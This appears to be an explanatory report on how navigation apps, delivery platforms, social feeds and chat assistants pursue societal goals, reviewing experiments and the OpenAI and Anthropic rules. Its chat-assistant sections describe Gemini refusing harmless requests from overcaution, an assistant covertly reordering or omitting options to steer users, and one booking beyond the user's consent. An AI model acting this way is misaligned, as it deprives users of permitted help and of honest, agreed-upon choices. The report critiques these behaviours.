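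This method assumes that without the feature, all of these drivers would have taken the fastest route. Some would surely have picked a shorter one anyway to save petrol, so the figure may include savings that the app didn't cause. The method also compares one car's fuel use on two routes, so it leaves out any effect the car has on surrounding traffic.

Arora, Cabannes and colleagues used a different baseline in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*. They simulated a day in Salt Lake City in December 2020 and compared the app's ordinary fastest routes with the routes drivers had been taking. The fastest routes cut travel time by 6.5 percent and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7 percent. For drivers whose route changed, the reductions were 12.5 and 3.4 percent. Google Maps can thus reduce emissions without any environmental goal, because lost or badly informed drivers waste fuel.

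That simulation also counted only the savings of drivers who followed the app. It kept everyone else on their old routes and didn't report whether their trips became faster or slower. Outside researchers have trouble filling such gaps because they lack data and can't see how the services' algorithms work, which is partly why *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities* relies on simulation.

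### When everyone takes the green route

A route that saves fuel for one car may not do so for thousands. Shi and colleagues assume that a car uses h litres per kilometre at a speed of v kilometres per hour:

h(v) = 0.00003968·(v − 73.4)² + 0.04275

The car is most efficient at about 73 km/h and uses more fuel per kilometre both on a fast motorway and in a traffic jam. Suppose a driver can choose between 12 kilometres of motorway at 100 km/h and 10 kilometres through town at 60 km/h. By this formula, the motorway route uses 0.85 litres and the town route 0.50, though the town route takes almost three minutes longer. If so many drivers follow advice to go through town that traffic there slows to 30 km/h, each of them uses 1.18 litres and would have used less fuel on the motorway.

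An app with live traffic data would stop recommending the town route before things got that bad, but only once the route was no longer greener for the next driver, which may be too late for everyone already on it. This kind of eco-routing is still selfish routing, except that each driver minimises a combination of time and fuel instead of time alone.

Shi and colleagues simulated eco-routing on the road networks of six American cities during the peak hour. Every driver minimised travel time in one version and a weighted sum of time and fuel in the others. Eco-routing lowered total emissions. In the earlier research they review, however, wider adoption of eco-routing lowered emissions in some cities but could raise them in others. Such studies have also found that lower emissions usually come with longer journeys.

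The simulation then added forecast population growth. In most of the cities, emissions grew faster than the population whether or not drivers used eco-routing, though better routes can lower the total. The paper also calls eco-routing "inefficient" in some cities, now or in the future. The term describes an unfavourable trend in the emissions saved and the time lost as the population grows, and doesn't mean that eco-routing raises emissions.

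As the cities grew, eco-routing drivers increasingly chose shorter routes, which crowded them onto the same few roads. Widening only 0.46 percent of the road links cut emissions by 3 percent and travel time by 28 percent. These gains may be overstated, because the model ties the number of trips to the population, so a wider road attracts no additional drivers. Bayen's warning about induced demand suggests that it would in reality.

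### A meal without a fork

Other services have used defaults to reduce waste, and one of the largest studies comes from food delivery in China. Customers of Eleme, a delivery platform owned by Alibaba, used to get disposable cutlery unless they declined it. Eleme then made "no cutlery" the default in some cities and gave customers who kept that default "green points", which they could put towards planting a tree.

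In *Reducing Single-Use Cutlery with Green Nudges* (*Science*, 2023), Guojun He and colleagues compared customers in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, where Eleme had made the change, with customers in other large Chinese cities. The share of orders without cutlery rose by 648 percent. They found no sign that the change hurt the platform's business. They estimated that extending it to all of China would save more than 21 billion sets of cutlery a year.

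The study measured what customers ordered, which makes it stronger evidence than a survey about what they would do. But Eleme didn't choose cities at random. It made the change in response to new local rules on waste, and the publicity around those rules may also have influenced customers. Eleme also introduced the default and the points together, so the result can't show how much each contributed.

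Cutlery was free, so customers who went without it saved no money. In that respect, leaving it out benefited only others, unlike choosing the fuel-efficient route. Yet most people lost very little, because many hadn't needed the cutlery they received under the old default. People eating at home had their own, and office workers without any could still ask for it.

The success of this default is therefore weak evidence that people will accept a real sacrifice for the environment. A default that added ten minutes to every commute might not get a similar result, because drivers would notice the lost time and could switch to the fastest route with one tap.

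### A green label for the wrong thing

Setting a green default or label also requires knowing which option is greener. This is easy with cutlery, because nobody throws away a set they never received. Hotels are much harder to compare.

In 2021, Booking.com introduced a "Travel Sustainable" label for hotels that reported practices such as saving water or avoiding single-use plastic. The Dutch consumer regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets, considered the programme potentially misleading, and Booking.com withdrew it in 2024. One objection was that the name could suggest that travelling to a hotel and staying there was sustainable.

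The label was based on what hotels said they did, which is only loosely related to the harm a guest's trip causes. Someone who flew across an ocean to a labelled resort would have produced far more emissions than someone who took a train to an unlabelled guesthouse. A small guesthouse might also use very little energy but never fill in the questionnaire, so a guest who wanted to do some good could have passed it over for a worse hotel. The Munich index for city trips had a related problem because it gave the price of the journey more weight than its emissions.

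Booking.com now shows certificates from outside organisations instead. Google's hotel search has similarly shown a badge for hotels certified by bodies such as Green Key or EarthCheck, according to Lozano-Aguilera. An independent check makes it harder for a hotel to exaggerate. But it doesn't help a traveller compare a certified hotel with an uncertified one, which may be just as green but unwilling to pay for the certificate.

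## Societal aims in social media feeds and chat assistants

When a social media platform ranks posts for a societal goal, it often tries to change how users feel about other people, whereas a default that leaves out cutlery changes only what arrives with a meal. Suppose a feed shows a Democrat fewer posts that call Republicans traitors. If this makes the reader less hostile, it benefits Republicans and everyone else who has to live with the hostility between the parties, so the argument from externalities applies here as it does to traffic. But the benefit depends on changing the reader's own attitudes, which many readers would say are none of the platform's business.

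People also disagree more about the goal. Sensors can measure whether traffic has sped up, but which posts damage democracy is a political question. People who write posts also have a stake in the ranking, because while a hotel that drops down a list loses bookings, they lose readers for their opinions.

Ordinary feeds are not neutral, though. They reward clicks, likes and shares, and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that found sensational posts and attacks on the other side get more of them.

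### Scoring posts for hostility

Clicks don't show whether a post made somebody think worse of their neighbours. Facebook has asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, but such surveys cover few posts. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a language model to assess posts instead. Social scientists had already defined many attitudes precisely enough for human coders to recognise them in text, so a model could apply the same definitions to every post.

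They took eight attitudes from an earlier political science study:

- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep one's distance from the other side
- biased judgement of politically charged facts

GPT-4 scored each post on all eight, and the higher the total, the further the post moved down the feed. In the weighted sum, a high total gave the post a low societal value. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.75 with human coders' scores, where 1 would mean perfect agreement about the order of the posts.

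In the first experiment, researchers scored a prepared set of political posts by hand and tested different feeds on 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans. People who saw the worst posts at the bottom reported less animosity towards the other party than people who saw a feed ranked by engagement. The difference was a quarter of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small. Removing and replacing the worst posts had a slightly smaller effect. A later experiment with 558 people used GPT-4's scores and again found a reduction of a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants didn't rate the re-ranked feeds as worse or see them as a threat to free speech, but these weren't their own feeds, and the re-ranking hadn't reduced the audience of anyone they followed.

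The list of attitudes also includes political judgements. A socialist or a libertarian may sincerely believe that cooperation between the two big parties has caused the country's problems. Someone also has to decide which judgement of a disputed fact is biased.

### The experiment on X

The next test used real feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, studied 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. X didn't have to cooperate, because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed and returned it in a new order. An earlier version of the paper, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes the procedure:

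1. A language model picked out the political posts, including posts about news and social issues.
2. It checked each of these for the eight attitudes. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as polarising.
3. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed every polarising post far down the treated group's feeds. Participants could still reach the posts by scrolling.
4. In a parallel experiment, with 529 people, it inserted extra polarising posts that agreed with the participant's own politics.
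5. Each experiment had a control group whose feed kept its usual order.

The study lasted ten days, and the extension changed nothing for the first three. After that, in the first experiment, it moved polarising posts down however much the user was likely to enjoy them. This rule was stricter than a weighted sum, in which likely enjoyment could have offset polarisation.

The effects below are differences from the control groups. Feelings and emotions are on scales from 0 to 100.

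| Measure | Fewer polarising posts | More polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to polarising posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The researchers calculate that a two-degree shift is about equal to the increase in American polarisation over three years. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be tiny. The result is more convincing because the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted, and because the effect didn't detectably differ between the parties.

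Nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted. Piccardi and colleagues measured it the day after the study ended, when the effects on anger and sadness were no longer significant. The participants were also unusual, since the study admitted only partisans who used X on a computer and whose feeds contained at least 5 percent political posts.

The researchers found no significant change in reposts, likes or time spent on X. Likes and reposts fell slightly in the group with fewer polarising posts, so a small commercial loss is possible. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but polarising political posts got no more than moderate ones. A platform might therefore be able to demote the most hostile posts without losing much of the engagement that politics brings.

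All the participants gave informed consent and received $20 for finishing. But the researchers told them only the essentials about the study's purpose, because people who know what researchers hope to find may answer accordingly. About 74 percent noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that hadn't happened. "Basically you can't notice anything in terms of the reranking," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site. Jia added that the team chose not to remove anything because of concerns about censorship.

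The participants had agreed to let researchers alter their feeds, without knowing in which direction. Some of them felt colder towards the other party than they otherwise would have. A platform that gave everyone the friendlier version would spare users that harm, but it would be altering most users' feeds without their agreement.

### Six months on three platforms

A week of treatment is short, because users take months to adapt to a changed recommender. Stray and colleagues ran a much longer experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. They analysed data from 9,386 consenting users, whom they had randomly assigned to a control group or to one of five new rankings. Outside researchers had proposed three of the rankings in a competition. Google's Jigsaw unit helped fund the other two, which used Jigsaw's classifiers.

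| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which, for example, liberals took a typically conservative view | Not significant |
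| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, about a tenth of what Jia and colleagues found with prepared feeds, although the two studies measured it somewhat differently. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. This was partly because they felt cooler towards their own party, which a loyal member might not consider an improvement.

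General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but there was no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. These null results matter because much of the case for reducing hostility is that hostility leads to worse things, and researchers disagree about how strong that link is.

The rankings also lowered an index of users' experiences on the platforms by 0.038 standard deviations. This loss is no smaller than the gain, although the two scales measure different things, so one number can't simply be subtracted from the other. Most of the loss came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and posts that contradict people's preconceptions may be unpleasant, or that the new posts displaced ones from accounts people had chosen to follow. The ranking that moved bridging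 posts up and toxic ones down is the most attractive of the five because it reduced polarisation about as much as Add News did, without a significant loss in users' experience.

Treated users spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. A platform's existing feed order therefore isn't always on the Pareto frontier between societal and business goals, and X may have had some room to improve one without sacrificing the other.

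The effects might be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking itself. A platform could change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and the extension couldn't. Politicians and journalists might also write less hostile posts if hostility no longer brought them attention, or they might learn to write hostile posts that the classifier labels compassionate. An experiment on a small share of users can't show which would happen.

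### Four ways into a chat assistant

A feed shows many posts, but a chat assistant may give a single answer, so users don't see the alternatives it left out. A societal goal can get into that answer at several points.

The first is training. Developers commonly have people compare a model's answers and then train the model towards the preferred ones. Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Agents*, note that this method tends to treat disagreement among the raters as noise. If most raters like a reminder about the climate and a third resent it, the model may learn to give the reminder.

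Google's Gemini is a well-known example of a training goal that had unintended results. In February 2024, users who asked its image generator for historical scenes got, among other things, 1940s German soldiers of various ethnicities. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people. Someone who asks for a picture of football players may well want that, but the tuning failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google stopped the feature from generating people while it worked on a fix.

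In effect, the system gave diversity about the same weight whether or not the user had asked for something specific. People spotted the mistake quickly because they know roughly what those soldiers looked like. A similar bias in the books or experts an assistant mentions would be harder to notice.

Societal aims can also enter a chat assistant through the rules its developer publishes for its models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI trains its models to follow these rules but acknowledges that they don't yet do so fully.

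The third is the instructions of the operator, the company that builds a product on someone else's model. A travel site might tell its assistant to suggest less crowded towns first, an instruction the traveller usually wouldn't see. Such instructions can have a strong effect. In a study that Forster and colleagues describe, telling a model in its assigned role to "act as a fair recommender" worked better than requesting fairness in the prompt. Prompts of this kind led to newer items from a wider range of genres but made recommendations significantly less accurate.

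Finally, an assistant may rely on other software to find options. If it calls a hotel search that ranks by a weighted sum, the weight λ also affects its answer, even if the assistant itself pursues no societal goal.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's unchangeable rules come first, followed by its other system-level rules, the instructions of the operator (whom OpenAI calls the "developer"), and those of the user. Defaults come last, and context can override them even without an explicit instruction. OpenAI has since updated the document, but the summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this order.

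OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's own aim, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The company argues that if its models chose which instructions to obey based on what OpenAI thinks is good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for a vast number of people. The Model Spec's "No other objectives" section, added in September 2025, also commits OpenAI to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. OpenAI had already said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which presented the February 2025 version, that it wanted to avoid steering users with an agenda.

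In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says it wants Claude to care about the people its actions affect as well as the people it talks to. This is a different starting principle, but the two companies are closer in practice, because Anthropic also wants Claude to focus more on not causing harm itself than on intervening against harms that nobody has asked it to address.

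OpenAI and Anthropic both discourage unasked moralising. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without insisting on discussing the ethics first. Anthropic lists unrequested lecturing among the failings of an overcautious assistant. Both companies do forbid helping with serious harms, such as weapons of mass destruction. Crowding and carbon emissions fall between these cases, because each user's share of the harm is small but the total is large.

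Anthropic's and OpenAI's wording differs most clearly on operators who work against users. Anthropic lets operators restrict what Claude does for users but not turn it against users' interests. OpenAI forbids using its models to manipulate people or undermine their autonomy. Within limits like these, it gives operators wide latitude because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. OpenAI promises people "transparency into the important rules and reasons" behind a model's behaviour in its own consumer products, but only encourages operators to offer the same.

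Competition can discourage restrictions that users notice, such as an assistant's refusal to discuss a rival's prices. It is much less effective against hidden preferences. A traveller who gets three pleasant suggestions has no reason to switch sites, even if one that was left out would have suited them better. This is also true when a site favours quiet towns to benefit residents rather than shareholders.

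Written rules only show what a company intends. In March 2026 OpenAI also released a set of tests that check its models against each section of the Spec. The company believes the results show a real improvement over time, although older models look a little worse because they are tested against newer rules. A test of overall compliance doesn't directly measure how often an assistant raises environmental concerns unasked, or how often it favours an operator at the user's expense.

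### Giving residents an agent

Forster and colleagues propose giving each group its own agent instead of having a single assistant weigh everyone's interests. Each agent is a language model, or sometimes a simpler program, instructed to pursue its group's goals. In their tourism example, a traveller types a request, and agents for users, providers and third parties each draw up a list. A voting rule combines the lists, and the traveller gets the result with an explanation of whether it meets the groups' goals.

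One of the voting rules they consider is the Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place on every list. Suppose there are three destinations, so that first place earns two points, second place one and last place none:

| Agent | Famous old town | Beach resort | Quiet hill town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Local businesses | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Residents | 0 | 1 | 2 |
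| **Total** | **2** | **4** | **3** |
| Environment | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total with a fourth agent** | **3** | **4** | **5** |

The resort wins with three agents. If the designer adds a fourth for the environment, the hill town wins, even though it was the traveller's last choice. The proposal allows designers to split third parties into several agents like this. Choosing the number of agents therefore has much the same effect as setting λ, even though each agent has one vote and the procedure looks fair.

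Voting has an advantage over negotiation between the agents because it leaves a record of how each group's list affected the result. When language models negotiate, the one that goes first or produces the most fluent arguments can dominate, and Forster and colleagues cite research in which models conformed to one another or settled on wrong answers.

The proposal's creators have yet to test it, though others have tried parts of the idea. Banerjee and others built a travel recommender with separate agents for popularity, sustainability and personal taste. They found that the method of combining the agents' lists strongly affected how stable the results were and how often the system made things up. Uchoa and others compared a language model acting as mediator with a single voting method. Mediation could favour marginalised groups, while voting tended to raise total utility. Another team found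 that different voting rules gave vastly different outcomes, so a comparison with only one rule is weak evidence about how mediation compares with voting in general.

None of these tests shows that an agent representing residents would pursue what residents want. Its instructions might come from interviews or surveys, or from a persona that a developer made up. A made-up resident might object to suitcases on the stairs but not mention the rent. Forster and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have done little to find out what the groups value and check it with them.

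### Saying it aloud

Suppose someone asks an assistant for flights from Munich to Berlin. The assistant could list the flights and add that the train takes about four hours and produces much lower emissions. Or it could put the train first without comment, or leave out the cheapest flight.

A traveller who reads the remark can ignore it, or reply that they have a connecting flight in Berlin and can't risk a late train, and the assistant can then correct its advice. A traveller who gets the altered list can't object, because they don't know it was altered. If the system has its facts wrong, as Google Maps may when it assumes that an electric car runs on petrol, the mistake is also more likely to go uncorrected.

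The same remark before every trip would be tiresome, and asking whether the journey is really necessary would be the kind of lecture both companies want to avoid. But many travellers would find the train's travel time and emissions useful, so a rule against moralising should allow an assistant to mention them. Otherwise a company that wants to reduce flying has a reason to do it through the ranking, where nobody will complain of being lectured.

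OpenAI's rules are stricter for an assistant that can make bookings. Since September 2025, such an assistant may act only within limits, including any subgoals and costs, that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. An assistant asked for a flight could suggest a train to protect the climate and wait for an answer, but it would break this rule if it bought the train ticket without the user's agreement.

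A feed could be just as open. The researchers on X withheld information from participants to keep the survey answers valid, but a platform has no such excuse. It could offer "fewer hostile posts" as a setting and explain what counts as hostile, though some of the people whose posts annoy others would probably leave it off.

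## What users accept, and what changes when they are told

An operator might not tell users about a societal goal because they could object to it or stop following the advice once they knew its purpose. Researchers have examined both possibilities, mostly in small studies. People seem fairly tolerant of goals that serve others, but most want to be told about them. On average, telling people hasn't made the steering less effective, although nearly all the evidence comes from studies of default options rather than rankings.

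### Thirty students and a lending site

*Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (Sonboli, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 30 students at an American university about provider fairness, which the researchers described as giving more exposure to items that a system consistently fails to recommend. Very few had thought about it before, but after a short discussion many said it mattered to them. One said that people who sell on Amazon or put music on Spotify start at a disadvantage to those the algorithm already favours.

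The interviewers then asked about Kiva, a site where people lend small sums to borrowers who can't get ordinary credit. They had the students imagine that Kiva recommended loans and tried to treat borrowers fairly. Many students wanted to know why borrowers in some regions got less money and what good a loan there could do. Others worried about being pushed, and one called such recommendations "manipulative in some sort of way". That student wanted the site to say briefly that it had changed the ranking, then show the whole list without highlighting anything. Several wanted to choose between a fair ranking and a purely personal one.

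The students had just heard about the problem from researchers who study it, which probably made them more sympathetic. Kiva is also an easy case because its lenders come to the site to help strangers. Somebody with a burst pipe may care less whether every plumber gets a fair share of attention. Thirty interviews are enough to learn what some people worry about, but too few to estimate how common each worry is.

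### Four lists of flats in Amsterdam

Balakrishnan and Wörndl (2021) measured some of these attitudes in *Multistakeholder Recommender Systems in Tourism*. They asked 101 people, recruited through forums and social media, to imagine booking an Airbnb flat in Amsterdam. The participants rated four lists without knowing whose interests each one served.

| Whose interests | Flats on the list | Positive ratings |
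|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Central, cheap and well rated | just over 64% |
| Hosts | Expensive for their size | about 37% |
| City | None within about 2 km of the centre | 46% |
| Platform | Booked most often | just under 60% |

The city's list did better than the hosts' list, probably because flats outside the centre were cheaper. But it also got more negative ratings than either the travellers' or the hosts' list. A traveller on a tight budget might be happy to stay further out, but one who wants to walk home from a concert loses what they most wanted.

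People gave these ratings without knowing that the list was meant to help Amsterdam, so the ratings show how well the flats suited them, not whether they were willing to help the city. Balakrishnan and Wörndl later revealed the reasons and asked whether knowing them would have affected people's choices, but their paper doesn't report the answers.

The survey also asked for views on recommenders in general:

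| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| I accept that other factors sometimes lead to results that don't perfectly match my requirements | 74 | 18 | 9 |
| The system should put my needs before those of other parties, such as rental providers | 76 | 13 | 12 |
| The system should tell me when it takes other parties' interests into account | 82 | 14 | 5 |

At least 49 people must have agreed with both of the first two statements, which are consistent because a person can accept an imperfect list and still expect to come first. The agreement of the 74 is weaker evidence of generosity than it looks, because "other factors" could include a sold-out hotel or a public holiday. The wish to be told is much clearer, because only five people disagreed with it.

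In *Understanding User Perspectives on Sustainability and Fairness in Tourism Recommender Systems*, Banik, Banerjee and Wörndl (2023) compared people's reactions to sustainable and unsustainable options. They concluded that including sustainable options can encourage tourists to visit less popular places. However, the recommendations were invented for the study, so it didn't test whether people would take a holiday in the places they approved of.

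Larger surveys have asked about nudges in general. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that a solid majority of Europeans and Americans support nudges, and that open ones get more support than covert ones. But Hagman and colleagues (2015) distinguish "pro-self" nudges, such as placing fruit at eye level in a canteen to help the diner, from "pro-social" nudges, such as preselecting a climate donation that takes the customer's money to help others. Someone might welcome the fruit and resent the donation, so overall support for nudges doesn't show whether people accept being steered for the sake of others.

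### Films that few people had heard of

People may not mind a moderate change to a list of recommendations when the new items still suit them. In *User Perception of Fairness-Calibrated Recommendations*, Alves, Jannach and colleagues (2024) recruited 500 people, most of them young women who used a Brazilian book review site. Each participant rated at least seven films, saw ten recommendations and picked one to watch later. For some groups, the system replaced about two of the ten films so that the list better matched the mix of popular and obscure films, or of large-budget and small-budget films, that the person had rated.

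About a fifth of these participants chose one of the replacements, which made up about a fifth of the list, so people apparently found them as appealing as the other films. These participants also didn't rate recommendation quality significantly lower than the control group did, though with about 70 completed questionnaires per group, the study could have missed a small drop.

The method helps explain this result because it recommended obscure films to people who had already shown an interest in them. It therefore suited their tastes while also helping the film-makers. Users might respond less well to a system that promoted the same little-known film to everyone.

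Music listeners reacted similarly in *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test*. Promoting less popular songs made the recommendations less familiar but didn't reduce satisfaction with them. Unfamiliar songs could also give listeners a sense of discovery, which could raise satisfaction.

Near the end of the film study, Alves and colleagues asked participants to say in their own words what makes a recommender fair. Many couldn't say, and the most common idea was that the films should match the user's own preferences. The researchers then asked whether it was fair for a system to recommend less popular films occasionally, and the average answer was about 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. People can evidently endorse fairness to film-makers when asked about it and still think of fairness mainly as getting what they like.

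### Eight euros for the climate

The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark". If so, an operator would have to choose between being open and being effective. *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with a default option to give up real money for others.

In June 2016, 214 students in Rotterdam each received €10. They could donate any whole number of euros to a fund that buys European emissions permits so that industry can't use them, and they kept the rest. One group typed an amount into an empty box. The other groups saw one button for giving the default of €8 and another for choosing a different amount. Some of them also saw a message about the default.

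| What the students saw | Average donation | Share who gave €8 |
|---|---|---|
| No default | €1.67 | 0% |
| €8 default without a message | €3.24 | 20% |
| Default, with a message that it might influence their decision | €2.49 | 7% |
| Default, with a message that it was meant to encourage higher donations | €2.92 | 15% |
| Default, with both messages | €2.85 | 17% |

Donations didn't differ significantly among the four default groups. Students who saw both messages still gave significantly more than those without a default. The messages didn't detectably make students feel angrier or more pressured. Bruns and colleagues conclude that a default can be both transparent and effective.

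However, the experiment was too small to show that disclosure doesn't reduce donations. The average donation was €0.39 lower with both messages than with the default alone. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published averages, runs from a fall of about €1.70 to a rise of about €0.90. The default had raised donations by only €1.57, so a fall at the low end of that range would erase its whole effect. The evidence is weakest for the message that mentioned only the default's influence, because donations in that group weren't significantly higher than without a default.

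Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2023), in *Nudging*, ran a similar experiment online with 623 people, whose average age was 45. The default was to give all of a €10 endowment to an environmental foundation, and the researchers paid out one decision in ten. Some participants read that the amount had been preselected, based on scientific findings, to maximize donations. They gave €4.89 on average, against €4.27 with the same default and no message. The confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about €0.35 to a rise of about €1.60, so disclosure is unlikely to have reduced donations much. But people without any default gave €4.13, only €0.14 less than those with the undisclosed default, so there was little effect for disclosure to undo.

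Schütze and colleagues also report that disclosure increased donations among people who took longer to decide. This finding is less reliable than the overall comparison because reading the message takes time, which may have affected who counted as slow.

Naming who is behind a nudge may matter more than explaining its purpose. In another experiment on climate donations, Bruns and Perino found that suggestions worked less well when people were told an expert or a political regulator had made them. A tourist might follow a tip about a quiet church, but hesitate after reading that the city council wanted visitors to go there.

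### What the experiments show together

The 2025 meta-analysis by Bruns and colleagues combines 117 comparisons between open and covert nudges from 23 publications. It found that disclosure made nudges more effective, a gain it describes as medium-sized, but found no overall effect on people's perceptions and intentions.

The size of that gain is doubtful. An earlier draft, *'Fear of the Light'* by Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, used 114 comparisons with almost 21,000 people and found an average effect close to zero, at 0.04 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.08). In the final version, the gain was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the few studies that also had a group without a nudge.

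The few studies that include a group without the nudge are especially useful because they show how much the nudge achieved on its own. Without such a group, nobody can tell whether disclosure left the nudge's effect intact or added a separate appeal. For example, the disclosure "This is meant to encourage higher contributions for the climate" reveals the nudge's purpose, but it also reminds people of a good cause.

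On the best available evidence, disclosure doesn't weaken defaults on average. The draft's estimate is precise enough to make even a small average loss unlikely, but results varied widely between studies, and disclosure could still weaken a particular nudge. Defaults account for 88 percent of the effects in the final version, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. An operator can't tell from these results how drivers would respond to a disclosed detour every morning for a year.

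The result may not apply to rankings. Someone who learns about an €8 default knows exactly what to change, but learning that an app has reordered a list of hotels for the city's benefit doesn't tell users which hotels it moved, and they might come to distrust all of them.

The form of the disclosure probably matters too. *Transparent by choice* reports that people are more likely to go along with a digital default when whoever set it volunteers its purpose. It criticises the usual practice of overwhelming people with convoluted legal information. A plain sentence next to the list might therefore build more trust than a paragraph in the terms of service, even if both satisfy a legal duty to disclose.

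### When an explanation informs

An explanation can tell people that a system is steering them, but it can also be used to persuade them to choose the option the system promotes. *Less is More* (2024), a study from Graz University of Technology, proposes "sustainability-aware persuasive explanations" for online shops, based on the principle that less is more, which shops don't usually build into their recommendations. The study tested the idea with users in three product categories and describes the results as promising for both acceptance and potential impact.

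An explanation can be persuasive without helping people understand their options. Suppose a shop recommends a small washing machine. Calling it "kind to the planet" gives the customer little more than a warm feeling. If the shop says that it "uses a fifth less water per load, but won't fit a double duvet", the customer has a reason to buy it and a reason not to. An explanation informs people to the extent that it helps them judge whether the recommendation is right for them, including by helping them reject it.

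In the film study, one explanation persuaded participants without informing them. One group saw ordinary recommendations, which the system had not adjusted for fairness, under a message that the list "may also include" lesser-known and lower-budget films. The message wasn't false, because it said only "may". On a scale from 1 to 7, these participants rated the recommendations' fairness at 6.12, compared with 5.54 in the group that got the same kind of list without the message.

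In another group, Alves and colleagues combined the budget adjustment with a message about smaller productions. The fairness rating was 5.98, compared with 5.53 for the same adjustment without a message. Yet 12 of the 15 replacement films this group chose had medium or large budgets, because the adjustment matched each person's own mix of films. A platform could apparently gain a reputation for fairness by adding one sentence, without giving small producers any more exposure.

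One way to check an explanation is to ask whether the operator would show the same words if the facts were different. If the shop would call any washing machine "kind to the planet", the customer learns nothing about this machine from the phrase.

Good information won't necessarily change what people choose. Khan, Herder and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of Fairness and its Impact on User Choices in Music Recommendation*, asked 28 people in the Netherlands to rank 20 songs by taste. They then labelled some songs, for example as the work of female artists or as associated with the queer community, and let people revise their rankings. Twenty-four changed nothing, and the other four made small changes.

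The participants had already committed to a ranking of the songs, and keeping it took no effort. Khan and colleagues therefore suggest giving such information before people choose. But perhaps the participants kept their rankings because they still preferred the same songs. An unchanged ranking is a good outcome if the label is meant to inform, and an operator who counts it as a failure was trying to persuade.

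### Sliders for 42 listeners

Letting people set the goal themselves would avoid much of this difficulty. In *User-Driven Fairness in Music Recommendations*, Khan, Nieuwkoop and Masthoff (2025) built a music recommender with four sliders and tested it with 42 people in the Netherlands, aged 19 to 25. Each participant picked ten favourite songs and set the sliders, which all started at 50. A language model then suggested ten more songs.

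| Slider | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 100 | Average setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Niche songs | Popular songs | 45 |
| Artist's gender | Same gender | Diverse genders | 43 |
| Artist's nationality | Same nationality | Diverse nationalities | 49 |
| Genre | Same genre | Diverse genres | 22 |

The participants liked having control. On scales from 1 to 7, they gave the prototype about 5.5 for control and 5 for fairness, compared with about 3.5 for their experience of existing music services. But no group used the same recommender without sliders, and everyone used the prototype only once, so the good ratings may partly reflect its novelty or the quality of its songs.

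A listener who moves the popularity slider towards niche songs has asked for them, so the system is now pursuing a goal the user chose. But giving users control doesn't guarantee the benefit to society that the designers hoped for. All but one of the participants said genre was important, and most used the genre slider to ask for more of what they already listened to. A platform that wanted to broaden people's tastes could end up narrowing them by offering this slider.

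The gender slider shows how hard it is to turn a societal goal into a personal setting. Female artists are under-represented in music recommendations, but the slider controls how closely the artists' gender matches the listener's. Moving it towards "same gender" would give male listeners more male artists and female listeners more female artists, so the same setting can help or harm female artists depending on who chooses it.

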